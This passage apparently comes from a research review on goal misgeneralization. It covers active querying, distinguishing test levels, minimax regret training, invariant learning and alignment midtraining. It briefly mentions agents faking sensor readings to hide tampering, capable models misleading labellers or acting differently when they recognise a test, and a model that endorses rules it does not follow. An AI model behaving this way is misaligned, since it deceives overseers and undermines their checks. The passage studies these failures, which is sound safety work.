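They also applied ACE to language models that detect tampering. Such a model is trained on cases where the sensors are always accurate, so "the outcome is good" and "the sensors report a good outcome" both fit the training data. In the new cases, an agent may have faked the readings. The agent never does this when the outcome really is good, so the two rules differ only when the sensors report a good outcome and the outcome is bad. The intended head is therefore the one that answers "no" when the heads disagree. The designer can choose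 it without labels, but only by knowing how the tampering works. The best existing method, which looks for signs of tampering in the sensor readings, scored higher than ACE on both datasets, though by less than a percentage point on one.

### Language models that ask the user

A language model can put its question in words. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, call a task ambiguous if some solutions meet every stated requirement but are not what the user wants. Their method has the model write a sample of possible solutions and several possible questions, and then work out how each solution would answer each question. If a fraction $p_k$ of the solutions give answer $k$, the question's score is

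$$-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k.$$

With 20 solutions, a yes-or-no question that splits them ten to ten scores 1 bit, and one that separates a single solution from the other 19 scores 0.29 bits. The model outputs the question with the highest score, adds the answer to the requirements and starts again. This is active querying that uses questions instead of photographs and ranks them again after each answer.

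They tested it on a guessing game about animals and on programming tasks. In the programming tasks, a question is a test case and the answer is either the correct output or a yes or no. In both settings, it found the right solution more often than simply asking the model for a good question. The advantage was smaller for the more capable models, and all the models they used are now old. Another result is more relevant to the choice of a rule. The questions were clearly less useful when they weighted the possible animals by the model's own probabilities than when they counted all the animals equally. The solutions a model rates most likely are not necessarily the ones the user has in mind.

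This method assumes that someone has already noticed the ambiguity. Noticing it is a separate skill, which *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tests by removing details from half of its tasks. A shopping request loses words such as "black" or "leather", and "put a mug in the cabinet" might become "put a mug somewhere". The agent can then ask for clarification or guess.

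Current agents mostly guess what users want instead of asking. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who often leave out some of what they want. On tasks that involved finding information, where most of the omissions occurred, only two models asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of runs: GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%). Of the 609 questions agents asked across all models and tasks, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated.

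Agents often failed to meet a missing requirement even after asking about it. In information tasks, they met the requirement they had asked about in 10 of 33 cases. With the original requests, agents met the same requirements 61% of the time. The sample is small and agents tended to ask on harder tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that asking does harm.

### When labels pick the wrong rule

In one of the failures in *PersonaCUABench*, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, so all four runs failed. The question was reasonable, but the users didn't know enough to answer it well.

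A labeller may also be unable to see the difference between the candidates. If a collapsed lung is too faint to make out on an X-ray, a doctor who guesses is equally likely to give either label, so the label is no evidence for either rule. Active querying can make this worse, because many of the inputs on which models disagree may be blurred or otherwise hard to judge. The choice in CoinRun was easy because anyone can see a coin. Choosing that image ruled out "go right", but it didn't confirm that $R_1$ tracks coins rather than, say, anything round and yellow.

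The labeller may also make the same mistake as the proxy. Suppose hurried labellers look at the background and answer "camel" 60% of the time when shown a cow on sand. The majority of five such labels then matches the background rule's answer about 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 matches it about 98% of the time. Extra labels only correct errors that are independent and less common than right answers, so asking more people doesn't help if they all judge by the background. A capable AI system might also learn to produce outputs that mislead labellers.

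Designers can't always tell when human feedback is reliable. Armstrong says in the AXRP interview that it would be easy to know if we already had the real human values to compare it with. Designers can partly check the feedback by giving labellers more time on a few inputs and seeing whether their answers change.

Finally, people may never see an input that separates the intended rule from the proxies. If one head uses the background and the other uses the object beside the car, as in the UrbanCars example, the labels will still favor one head but may not reveal that both ignore the car. The inputs that would reveal this most directly are those where both heads give the same wrong answer, and active querying ranks these last because the heads agree on them.

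A designer can guard against this by setting aside part of the labelling budget for random inputs on which all the candidates agree. If the candidates are all wrong on 5% of such inputs, accurately labelling about 60 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. But if the pool contains no photograph of a cow on sand or a camel on grass, even labelling all of it won't help, and someone has to find or create such a photograph.

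## Choosing with new situations

A designer can take a photograph of a cow on sand if none exists. A designer who trains agents in a simulator can build whole levels in which the intended and proxy goals call for different behaviour. CoinRun records whether the agent got the coin, so designers don't have to label each input. Once the coin is moved away from the right-hand end, that record provides outside information about which goal is intended.

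### Building a distinguishing test

The designer names a suspected proxy and then changes the environment so that the proxy no longer coincides with the intended goal. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) did this with mazes and CoinRun in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the study by Langosco and colleagues. In the training mazes, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. To test for the proxy "go to the corner", they put the cheese in random places, and the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

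Sometimes a new situation can separate the two goals by changing a ratio. In another of their games, the agent collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens with one. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest.

Everything else should stay as it was in training. If the test mazes were also larger, an agent might miss the cheese because it got lost. The designer also has to check that the change separates the goals. If walls cut off the cheese, every policy gets zero true reward, and the designer learns nothing about the agent's goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal gets a true reward more than a chosen margin below the best possible. Other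 policies that are best for the proxy may stay within that margin. If walls cut off the corner instead of the cheese, no policy can reach the corner, so all policies are equally good for the proxy goal, including one that goes straight to the cheese.

A raw success rate is hard to interpret. Koch and colleagues counted two kinds of failure in CoinRun: the agent died or got stuck, or it missed the coin and reached the end of the level. Only the second suggests a wrong goal. Successes are ambiguous too, because Armstrong and colleagues' baseline policy of random moves to the right got 55.5% of the moved coins. If an agent that pursues coins would get 90% of them, one success multiplies the odds of "get the coin" over "go right" by only about 1.6, while one miss divides them by about 4.5. With 100 test levels, chance alone typically moves a success rate by about 5 points, more than the gap between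 that baseline and Armstrong and colleagues' trained agent.

The test separates the two goals better if the agent can't satisfy both. In a maze game that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, the intended goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. The episode ends when the agent reaches either one, so it can't pick up the cheese on its way to the dish. To confirm that failing agents were competent, they also measured how often these agents achieved the proxy goal and how well they did in ordinary levels. Some test mazes had no solution, so they used agents trained only on levels where the cheese and dish were apart to show how high a score was realistic.

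### Mixing moved coins into training

A designer with several trained agents can use a test like this to choose one. The same levels can also go into training, where the reward will favour the intended goal. Koch and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin in a random place 0%, 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time, then tested them all with the coin always in a random place.

With no moved coins in training, the agent often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This happened much less often with 2%, and less often still with higher shares. adamShimi, commenting on the accompanying blog post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), read the chart as showing that 2% cut the failures to about a third. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite the same result as evidence that 2% prevents goal misgeneralization, which seems too strong if a third of the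 failures remained.

It is surprising that so few levels had such an effect. If an agent that always goes right still gets about 55% of moved coins, it loses less than 1% of the available reward when 2% of coins have moved. That loss was apparently enough to change what the agent learned.

The commenter also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often when training included moved coins. Perhaps these agents had learned that they should do something more complicated than going right, but weren't yet good at it. If so, a designer who counted only coins would underestimate how much the agents' goals had improved.

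The training levels don't have to cover every place where a coin might later appear. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level, the resulting agent coped with coins anywhere in the level. But the coin's position varied in all the training levels, so this doesn't show that moving the coin slightly in a few levels would be enough.

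### Letting an adversary find the rare levels

In all of these experiments, someone had already suspected the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a method that searches for levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, without anyone having to specify the proxy.

They compared it with ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed distribution and maximises the average reward. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99.9% of mazes and the total reward in a maze is between 0 and 1. An agent that always goes to the corner then comes within 0.001 of the best possible average. More generally, if training accepts any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average, and the share of distinguishing levels is at most $\varepsilon$, it can accept a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. Whether training finds such a policy depends on inductive bias.

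The alternative uses regret, the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward that the agent's policy earns there:

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

An agent that takes the shortest path to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there. When the cheese is elsewhere and within reach, the agent's regret is high. Minimax regret training adds an adversary, a program that selects levels to make the regret as high as possible, while the agent learns to make it as low as possible:

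$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda),$$

where $\Lambda$ is a distribution over levels and $G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the average regret under it. As long as the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary does best by selecting mazes with the cheese away from the corner. However rare these mazes were originally, they now make up much of the agent's training. Once the agent does well in them, their regret falls and the adversary moves on to other levels.

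If the agent can see the whole level, a single policy could in principle act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of the levels, even one made up entirely of distinguishing levels. This guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see everything relevant about the level, because there may then be no single policy that does well in every level.

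The adversary looks for high regret rather than low reward. This matters because an impossible maze gives low reward but has zero regret, since no policy could have done better. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that looked for low reward, it filled most of its collection with mazes where the agent couldn't reach the cheese. The agents learned little and failed even in ordinary mazes.

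In practice, the adversary can't check every level. One version draws new levels from the training distribution, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest estimates in a stock that the agent trains on. A second version, ACCEL, also makes small edits to levels in the stock. In the main experiments, these edits could make more distinguishing levels from a rare existing one, but not from an ordinary level.

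Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these methods on three maze games: cheese that is usually in the corner, cheese that is usually on the dish, and keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 10% down to 0.001%, and also tried 0% and 100%. Ordinary training needed a share of about 10% in the corner game and in keys and chests, and about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, all the adversarial methods succeeded at 1%. ACCEL did well in all three games at every share above zero, but only when it had the exact regret.

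Calculating the exact regret requires the best possible score in each level, which the researchers computed with a program written for each game. For a harder task, a designer would have to estimate that score. The more realistic estimate of regret used the agent's best score so far in each level. In keys and chests, agents rarely got a high score by chance in the distinguishing levels, where chests were scarce, so the estimates were misleading and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

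The share that ordinary training needs also depends on how prominent the proxy is. The dish game encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's position once. When each position was encoded once, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small shares. Longer training helped only slightly. In the dish game, ordinary training still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the adversarial methods did after 200 million.

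With no distinguishing levels, the adversary had nothing to find, and the methods in the main experiments failed. A version of ACCEL whose edits could put the cheese anywhere succeeded, but the researchers had supplied the distinguishing levels through the editing program.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues "assume the ability to train in distinguishing levels, once identified", and "a reliable reward signal in favor of the true goal in distinguishing levels". Together, these assumptions supply the outside information. The adversary doesn't require a description of the proxy, but it does require the true reward in situations that may never have come up before. Regret is relative to a reward function, and the method cannot check whether that function matches what the designer wanted. If the designer had mistakenly written a reward for reaching the corner, the same adversary would have trained the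 agent to go to the corner more reliably.

This is easy to overlook in a maze, where one line of code can define the reward for every possible level. With an assistant that writes reports, someone may have to judge the result in each unusual case, and these are often the hardest to judge.

### Looking for a rule that holds in every environment

A designer without a simulator may still have labelled data from several places. Invariant learning looks for a rule that works the same way in all of them. Suppose both animals are equally common, and the background matches the animal in 95% of photographs from one country and 75% from another. Grass then gives odds of 19 to 1 in favour of "cow" in the first country, but only 3 to 1 in the second. A classifier that uses the background can't weight it correctly in both countries, whereas a cow's shape is equally strong evidence in both.

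Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, turns this into a constraint. It learns a set of features $\Phi$ and a final classifier $\beta$ that uses them, and minimises the average loss $\mathcal{L}^{e}$ over the environments $e$ in a set $\mathcal{E}$:

$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\mathcal{L}^{e}(\Phi,\beta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \beta\in\arg\min_{\beta'}\mathcal{L}^{e}(\Phi,\beta')\ \text{ for every } e.$$

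The constraint requires the same final classifier to be the best one in every environment, which rules out relying on the background in the two-country example.

Invariant learning doesn't require anyone to name the proxy, but someone has to divide the data into environments and assume that the intended rule is the one that stays the same across them. There also have to be enough environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out how many the method needs. In the paper's model, each feature is a noisy number whose average is $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, and $\mu$ is the same in every environment for the intended features but varies for the proxy features.

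A classifier can satisfy the constraint by using the sum of two unstable proxies, such as the background and an object beside the animal. In this example, the two have equal noise. In the first environment, $\mu$ is 3 for the background and 1 for the object, and in the second it is 1 and 3, so their sum averages 4 or −4 in both. A third environment in which both values are 1 would reveal that the sum is unstable too, because it would average 2 or −2 there.

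Rosenfeld and colleagues proved the general result for data that mix the features linearly. Let $d_e$ be the number of proxy dimensions and $E$ the number of environments, each with unlimited data. If $E>d_e$, the method recovers the intended rule, except in some degenerate cases. If $E\le d_e$ and the proxies vary independently enough, some combination of proxies looks stable in every environment. A classifier that adds this combination to the intended features has a lower training loss than the intended rule, so the method selects it. With a hundred such proxy dimensions, the method needs 101 environments. Photographs probably contain far more possible proxies than a typical dataset has environments.

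Arjovsky and colleagues were more optimistic. Their theorem also required many environments, in proportion to the number of parameters in the feature map, but they called it pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They suggested that in such problems only the causal features can look the same in two different environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) analyses a small case with two binary features where two environments are enough to identify the invariant rules. A practical version of IRM still failed there because its criterion for invariance differed from true invariance, and more environments would not have fixed that.

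When the data mix the features in a nonlinear way, as photographs do, having a certain number of training environments no longer guarantees that the method will find the intended rule. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a classifier that follows the intended rule on almost all of the training data but relies on the proxies in environments unlike the training ones. It comes very close to satisfying the method's constraint, so the constraint does little to rule it out. If the proxies' links with the label are strongly reversed in a new environment, the classifier gets nearly everything wrong. The construction doesn't show that training will find such a classifier. But to rule it out, the training environments would have to roughly cover the range of possible ones, and ordinary training should then do about as well as the method.

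An adversary with a simulator can keep producing new environments where the current policy fails, which is an advantage over using a fixed handful of environments. A hospital can't produce new patients in this way.

### Whether passing one test predicts passing another

If a model passes a test in which the background is misleading, a designer might hope that this shows a general tendency to learn the intended rule. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) looked for such a tendency in language models in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* They fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo 2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained each model on one of two standard datasets and tested it on seven others, including HANS, which was designed to catch models that rely on superficial cues.

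No model did well on everything. The largest model in each family had these accuracies after fine-tuning on the dataset SNLI, where chance on every test was 50%:

| Dataset | OPT 30B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (used for training) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

A designer who chose between the two models by SciTail scores would pick OPT, and one who used PAWS scores would pick OLMo 2.

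Scores on different tests can still rise and fall together because some models are simply better at the task. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues measured each model repeatedly during fine-tuning. At each checkpoint $t$, they predicted the score on test $d$ from the score on the training task, and kept the difference:

$$e^{d}_{t}=s^{d}_{t}-f^{d}(s^{\text{train}}_{t}).$$

Here $s$ is an accuracy and $f^d$ is the fitted prediction. Overall, checkpoints that did unexpectedly well on one test did not tend to do unexpectedly well on others. They would be expected to if passing one test reflected a general tendency to learn the intended rule. The same two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and the correlations did not get stronger in larger models.

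This evidence is limited because it covers one language task and fairly small, old models, and several of OPT's scores were so close to chance that their variation may have been mostly noise. It doesn't rule out broad generalization, but it does show that a designer shouldn't assume it after one good result.

A more basic reason for caution is that a test can only distinguish between rules that call for different behaviour in that test. Even if an agent collects the coin every time it is moved, it may be pursuing any round, yellow object rather than coins specifically.

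A well-built test for one proxy tends to miss the others. The designer keeps everything else as it was in training so that a failure has only one likely explanation, but this means every other proxy still leads to the same behaviour as the intended goal. For example, the maze agent that followed colour rather than shape had in effect already passed a test for "go to the corner", because its target was in random places during training. But colour and shape still went together in that test.

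A failed test can also leave some ambiguity about which proxy an agent has learned. In the 2022 version of their study, Koch and colleagues examined the CoinRun agent, which has one output that chooses actions and another that predicts future reward. The predicted reward was highest next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. Moving the coin had already shown that neither output tracked it. The test with the permeable wall, which the agent went straight through, was needed to show that the two outputs had learned different proxies.

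Designers can therefore use both tests that change one feature at a time and tests that change many at once. The first kind helps to explain a failure, and the second makes it more likely that an unsuspected proxy will lead to different behavior from the intended goal. Testing many changes at once can quickly become a lot of work, because ten features with two settings each have 1,024 combinations and the designer has to know the right answer for each one tested.

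Even a broad search covers only what the simulator can vary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested some of their trained agents in a single maze with the cheese in 122 positions, and found positions where agents trained with certain methods still failed. They could find these failures because their program could move the cheese. If nobody thought to program a game's coins in any colour but yellow, no adversary will find a level with a blue one. A capable model may also behave differently if it recognises that a situation is a test.

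## Choosing with causal knowledge or a written statement of intent

A designer who can't set up a new situation may still know the right answer to it. For example, a designer can know that a cow on sand is still a cow without photographing one, because they have the causal knowledge that the animal determines the label and the background only tends to accompany the animal. Designers of language models can also describe the motives they want in ordinary prose. Perfectly confounded labels contain neither kind of information, so someone has to add it.

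### Two causal graphs for the same photographs

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Suppose half of the photographs come from pastures and half from deserts. The place determines both the animal and the background, so an arrow runs from the place to each of them. The remaining arrow leads to the label. It starts at the animal if the labellers were naming animals (the animal graph), or at the background if they were sorting landscapes and used "cow" as a code for pasture (the background graph).

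Both graphs produce the same training set. Half the examples show a cow on grass with the label "cow", and half show a camel on sand with the label "camel". The graphs differ only in their predictions about interventions. An intervention sets one variable by hand, which cuts the arrows leading into it and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged.

| Share of photographs labelled "cow" | Animal graph | Background graph |
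|---|---|---|
| Among photographs that happen to show sand | 0% | 0% |
| If someone puts sand behind every animal | 50% | 0% |
| If someone puts a cow in every photograph | 100% | 50% |

The top row describes the training data, and no amount of such data will show which graph is right. But a designer who has read the labelling instructions knows this, and can fill in the other two rows without taking new photographs.

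Causal knowledge describes how the labels were produced, which may not be what the designer wants the model to learn. If hurried labellers went by the background, the causal graph in which the background determines the label is correct, but a designer who wants a model that recognises animals should still reject the rule that produced the labels.

### Why the data cannot supply the graph

A learner could perhaps work out the causal graph on its own, at least from data with some exceptions. Invariant learning can do this in some cases if someone has divided the data into environments, because a proxy's link with the label changes between environments. Some later methods try to infer the division too. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that this is impossible in general without further assumptions or information.

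Their example has a label and two features, which they illustrate with the shape and colour of handwritten digits. The data come from two environments of equal size, and there are two possible stories about what causes the label:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Both mixed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If shape causes the label:** shape matches it | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| colour matches it | 80% | 90% | 85% |
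| **If colour causes the label:** shape matches it | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| colour matches it | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Anyone who can see the environments separately can pick out the feature whose link with the label is stable. But in the mixed data, every combination of features and label has the same frequency under both stories. For example, both features match the label in 63.75% of examples under either story. The general theorem shows that any data mixed in this way could also have come from another causal process, with at least one of the proxy features among the causes.

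Lin and colleagues built both versions as image datasets. EIIL, which treats whatever an ordinary model relies on as the proxy, scored 67.2% in new conditions when shape was the cause and 17.8% when colour was. Invariant risk minimization, which they gave the environment labels, scored 66.4% and 84.7%. EIIL therefore did well with shape because its assumption happened to suit that dataset.

Their own method uses side information $Z$, such as the time or place of each observation, to divide the data into groups $\rho(Z)$. Write $H(Y\mid X)$ for the uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known, $X_v$ for the intended features and $X_s$ for a proxy feature. The side information has to meet two conditions:

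$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v) \quad\text{for every grouping } \rho,$$
$$H(Y\mid X_s)-H(Y\mid X_s,\rho(Z))\ge C>0 \quad\text{for some grouping } \rho.$$

The upper condition means that once the intended features are known, knowing the group gives no further information about the label. The lower condition means every proxy's link with the label changes under some grouping. Given some technical assumptions, the method finds the intended features if both conditions hold, and can choose the wrong ones if either fails.

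Choosing $Z$ requires some causal knowledge, because any variable that directly causes the label, or results from it, violates the upper condition. In one test, models learned to recognise types of land cover from satellite data outside Africa and were then tested in Africa. Ordinary training scored 58.3%. The method scored 66.1% with location as side information and 62.5% with climate. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score with climate to climate being informative about the land cover itself.

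Under perfect confounding, the lower condition can't hold for any $Z$. The background determines every label, so $H(Y\mid X_s)$ is zero and no grouping can reduce it. Knowing when and where each photograph was taken doesn't help if every photographed cow stands on grass. The designer has to supply the causal claim in some other form.

### Edited examples

One way for a designer to supply causal knowledge is to edit a photograph, for example by cutting out a cow, pasting it onto sand and keeping the label "cow". This creates a distinguishing example whose label comes from the designer's belief that changing the background doesn't change the animal. Some methods use generated images to make the models in an ensemble differ, but those images have no labels.

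*Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes a way to make such pairs from Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land and water. The method uses an outline of the bird to keep its pixels unchanged and replaces the background with a real one of the opposite type. Blacking out or blurring the background would be simpler but would produce images unlike anything the classifier saw in training. The new background is also chosen independently of the kind of bird.

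A pair like this can help a designer choose between finished candidates. The animal rule gives the same answer to both images, while the background rule changes its answer. The designer still has to specify that the answer should stay the same, because someone who wanted to classify landscapes could use the same pair to pick the other candidate.

Editing works well for an image of a bird because the bird is easy to separate from the background. Deciding what to hold fixed is harder when the intended feature and the proxy are entangled. For example, an editor who removes every sign of illness from an X-ray except the collapsed lung needs to know which signs are part of the disease and which only occur alongside it.

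### Marked regions and heat maps

A designer can also point out the part of the image that matters and use a heat map to compare it with the part a network uses. Grad-CAM, the heat-map method mentioned earlier with the DivDis heads, starts from a late layer of the network that still preserves spatial information. It weights each of that layer's channels by how strongly the score for the chosen class responds to it, adds up the weighted channels and keeps only the positive values.

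Lee and colleagues used two heat maps to choose the head that relied on the vehicle, but they would have chosen the other head from the same heat maps if they had wanted a digit classifier. They suggest automating the comparison using the boxes or outlines that some datasets already include. That would save time, but someone would still have to decide whether the objects inside them are the ones the labels are about.

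The same idea can guide training. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, drew on boxes around the object and measured how much of the heat map fell inside them:

$$\text{EPG}=\frac{\sum_{p}M_{p}A^{+}_{p}}{\sum_{p}A^{+}_{p}}.$$

Here $A^{+}_{p}$ is the positive importance of pixel $p$, and $M_p$ is 1 inside the box and 0 outside. Training minimises the usual classification loss minus a multiple of this score, which encourages the network to get the labels right while relying on pixels inside the box.

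They tried this on a perfectly confounded version of Waterbirds, with boxes for only 1% of the training images. They then reversed the task, asking for the background instead of the bird and marking everything outside the box. These are the accuracies on images of waterbirds on land:

| | Ordinary training | With marked regions |
|---|---|---|
| Bird wanted, inside of box marked | 43.4% | 56.1% |
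| Background wanted, outside of box marked | 56.6% | 62.8% |

The two figures for ordinary training add up to 100% because they come from scoring the same answers against opposite answer keys. Both tasks also used the same training images and labels. Only the scoring changed, and that was enough to push the network towards whichever rule the researchers had asked for.

The effect was fairly weak, since 56.1% is not far above guessing. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) later got better results with similar information. It reports state-of-the-art worst-group accuracy on the fully confounded birds, using object outlines and no mismatched birds. The method still worked when the outlines were too large or cut off part of the bird, and even plain boxes gave a notable improvement.

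A single phrase can be enough to mark the relevant part of an image. In *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) gave phrases such as "a photo of a bird" to CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images. For each training image, they made a heat map of the regions that CLIP matched to the phrase. They then trained a separate classifier and penalized it for sensitivity to pixels outside those regions. When birds and backgrounds were perfectly confounded, this improved worst-group accuracy by 15%.

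The person only has to say what the task is about, without knowing that backgrounds are a problem or naming the two classes. CLIP supplies the knowledge of what a bird looks like, which it got from captions people wrote. A phrase about forests and beaches would presumably have directed the classifier to the background instead. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also finds that language guidance reduces reliance on proxies, both for images of birds and for photographs of celebrities.

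However, Rao and colleagues warn that many methods for making heat maps are often unfaithful to what the network computes. In simple cases, the maps do seem to track it. *Attention IoU* (2025) trained networks on images in which the background matched the bird in 50% to 100% of cases. As that share rose, worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21%, and the heat maps shifted from the bird to the background. But marking an object can't teach a network to use its shape rather than its colour, because both occupy the same pixels.

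### Putting the intended motive into documents

The examples used to train a language model can fit several motives, just as photographs can fit several rules. Alignment midtraining is meant to establish the intended motive before the model sees those examples. After a model's general training on text, developers train it further on documents about the values or rules it should follow. These documents read like ordinary memos, articles and manuals rather than conversations. The developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good behaviour, hoping it will interpret them in light of what it has read.

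Chloe Li, Wichers and colleagues first reported in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) that such documents can shape what a model generalizes from examples that fit more than one value. In one experiment, they trained models on documents that connected cream cheese with either affordability or America, then fine-tuned them to favour it. They also measured how often AI agents misbehaved in a set of tests. For one model, Qwen2.5-32B, the rate was 0.68 at the start, 0.48 after fine-tuning on good examples, and 0.05 when the model was trained on documents before that fine-tuning.

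Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested the released versions of that model and got similar rates, 0.67, 0.48 and 0.03. The cream cheese result was less solid when they approximately reproduced it on six models. Documents about America might make a model more pro-American whatever examples follow, which wouldn't show that they change how it interprets the examples. To separate these effects, they measured the strength $T$ of each value with and without documents and examples, and checked whether

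$$T_{\text{both}}-T_{\text{examples only}}-T_{\text{documents only}}+T_{\text{neither}}>0.$$

This was clearly positive in six of twelve cases, marginally so in one, and indistinguishable from zero in the other five.

### Two motives that fit the same examples

Baines and colleagues also built a setting in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. The clerk might be following the Charter, a set of rules about which crews qualify and whose turn it is, none of which involves price. Or it might be following a motive called Coin, which is to maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. The prices in each fine-tuning example could be set so that both motives selected the same crew, and the model's reply gave only that crew's name.

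The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, first trained on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents about clerks with one of the motives, or only on unrelated text. It then trained on 8,192 examples. In some runs, 164 of these (2%) showed the clerk acting on one motive where the two conflicted. The table shows how often the model chose the Charter's crew (first number) and the cheapest crew (second number) in new cases where the motives conflicted. The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable.

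| Documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour Coin | 2% favour Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About Charter | 90% / 7% | 13% / 82% | 92% / 5% |
| About Coin | 5% / 92% | 0% / 62% | 38% / 46% |
| Unrelated | 37% / 55% | 5% / 92% | 77% / 9% |

When all the examples were ambiguous, the documents almost entirely determined which motive the model acted on. This is good evidence that a written statement of intent can determine which rule a model follows when more than one fits the data.

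But 164 conflicting examples outweighed the Charter documents. Conflicting examples had a weaker effect on the model trained on documents about Coin, which still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the Charter's. Increasing the Charter documents from 190 million to a billion tokens only raised the share of cases in which the model followed the Charter from 13% to 17% after the 2% of Coin examples.

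Bayes' rule suggests that a learner should switch to Coin here, so the switch may not be a failure of the method. The documents set the starting odds, the ambiguous examples don't change them, and 164 examples that all favour Coin are strong evidence for Coin. If those examples show what the designer wants, the model was right to follow them. But a designer who writes down an intention is often worried about flaws in the data, such as a few careless examples that all lean the same way, and the model had no way to tell whether the 164 examples were a mistake or a correction.

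Bayes' rule doesn't explain everything, though. In another run, 10% of examples favoured the Charter and 10% favoured Coin, and most of the documents' effect disappeared. If each example were equally strong evidence, the two sets would have cancelled out and the documents would still have determined the choice. Perhaps the model learned a mixture, such as sometimes following the Charter and sometimes saving money, which fits those examples better than either motive does alone.

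### Description without examples

About half of the Charter documents worked through specific cases, so they contained something close to demonstrations. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, Baines and colleagues replaced that half with the same amount of general description. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the model chose the Charter's crew in 22% of conflicts if it had read only unrelated text, 65% if it had read the usual documents, and only 37% if it had read description alone.

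Removing worked cases made almost no difference for Coin, where the model chose the cheapest crew 79% of the time instead of 81%. That may be because "choose the cheapest" is easy to apply from a description and models already tended to do it. The Charter, by contrast, has seven clauses that can decide between crews, and the model has to apply them in order.

Designers most need a written statement for behaviour they can't demonstrate, so the researchers also left two of the seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. This time the examples showed the clerk following the Charter against its financial interest. The models learned the other five clauses almost perfectly, with or without documents. On the two missing clauses, documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for Gemma 3 27B.

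In a separate test, models read about an invented programming language, "Python 4", and then trained on programs that used four of its rules. This made them less likely to use four other rules they had only read about. The models may have taken the examples to cover the whole language.

The fine-tuning method also mattered. With reinforcement learning on ambiguous cases and no written reasoning, a model given text about the Charter followed it only 8 points more often than a model without that text. When the model could reason first, it often went through the Charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew.

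Most of these results come from a single training run per condition in one fictional setting, and Baines and colleagues expect that the leading companies have better methods. The other evidence they review is mixed. Anthropic researchers found that improvements from documents about Claude's constitution could persist through later reinforcement learning, but OpenAI researchers found that such effects tend to disappear when a model is trained to reason. It seems that documents can supply outside information, but how much of it survives depends heavily on the examples the model is trained on afterward.

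A simpler way to use a written statement is to give it to the model at the time of the task. In these tests, reminding a Charter-trained model to follow the Charter by name had no significant effect, but giving it the full rules made it follow them more often.

### What inspecting a model can supply

The model that switched to Coin after 164 examples still knew the Charter. In conversation, it described and endorsed the rules about as often as the model that kept following them. Asking a model about its motives can therefore give the wrong answer even about which rule it learned.

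Looking at a model's internal workings may do better, and some results seem to show that this removes the need for outside information. In the best example, *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender and profession were perfectly confounded. They then removed the classifier's reliance on gender without using any biographies of female professors or male nurses.

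The classifier was built on Pythia-70M, a language model that was small even then. Its individual neurons are hard to interpret, so they used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal activity $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few features:

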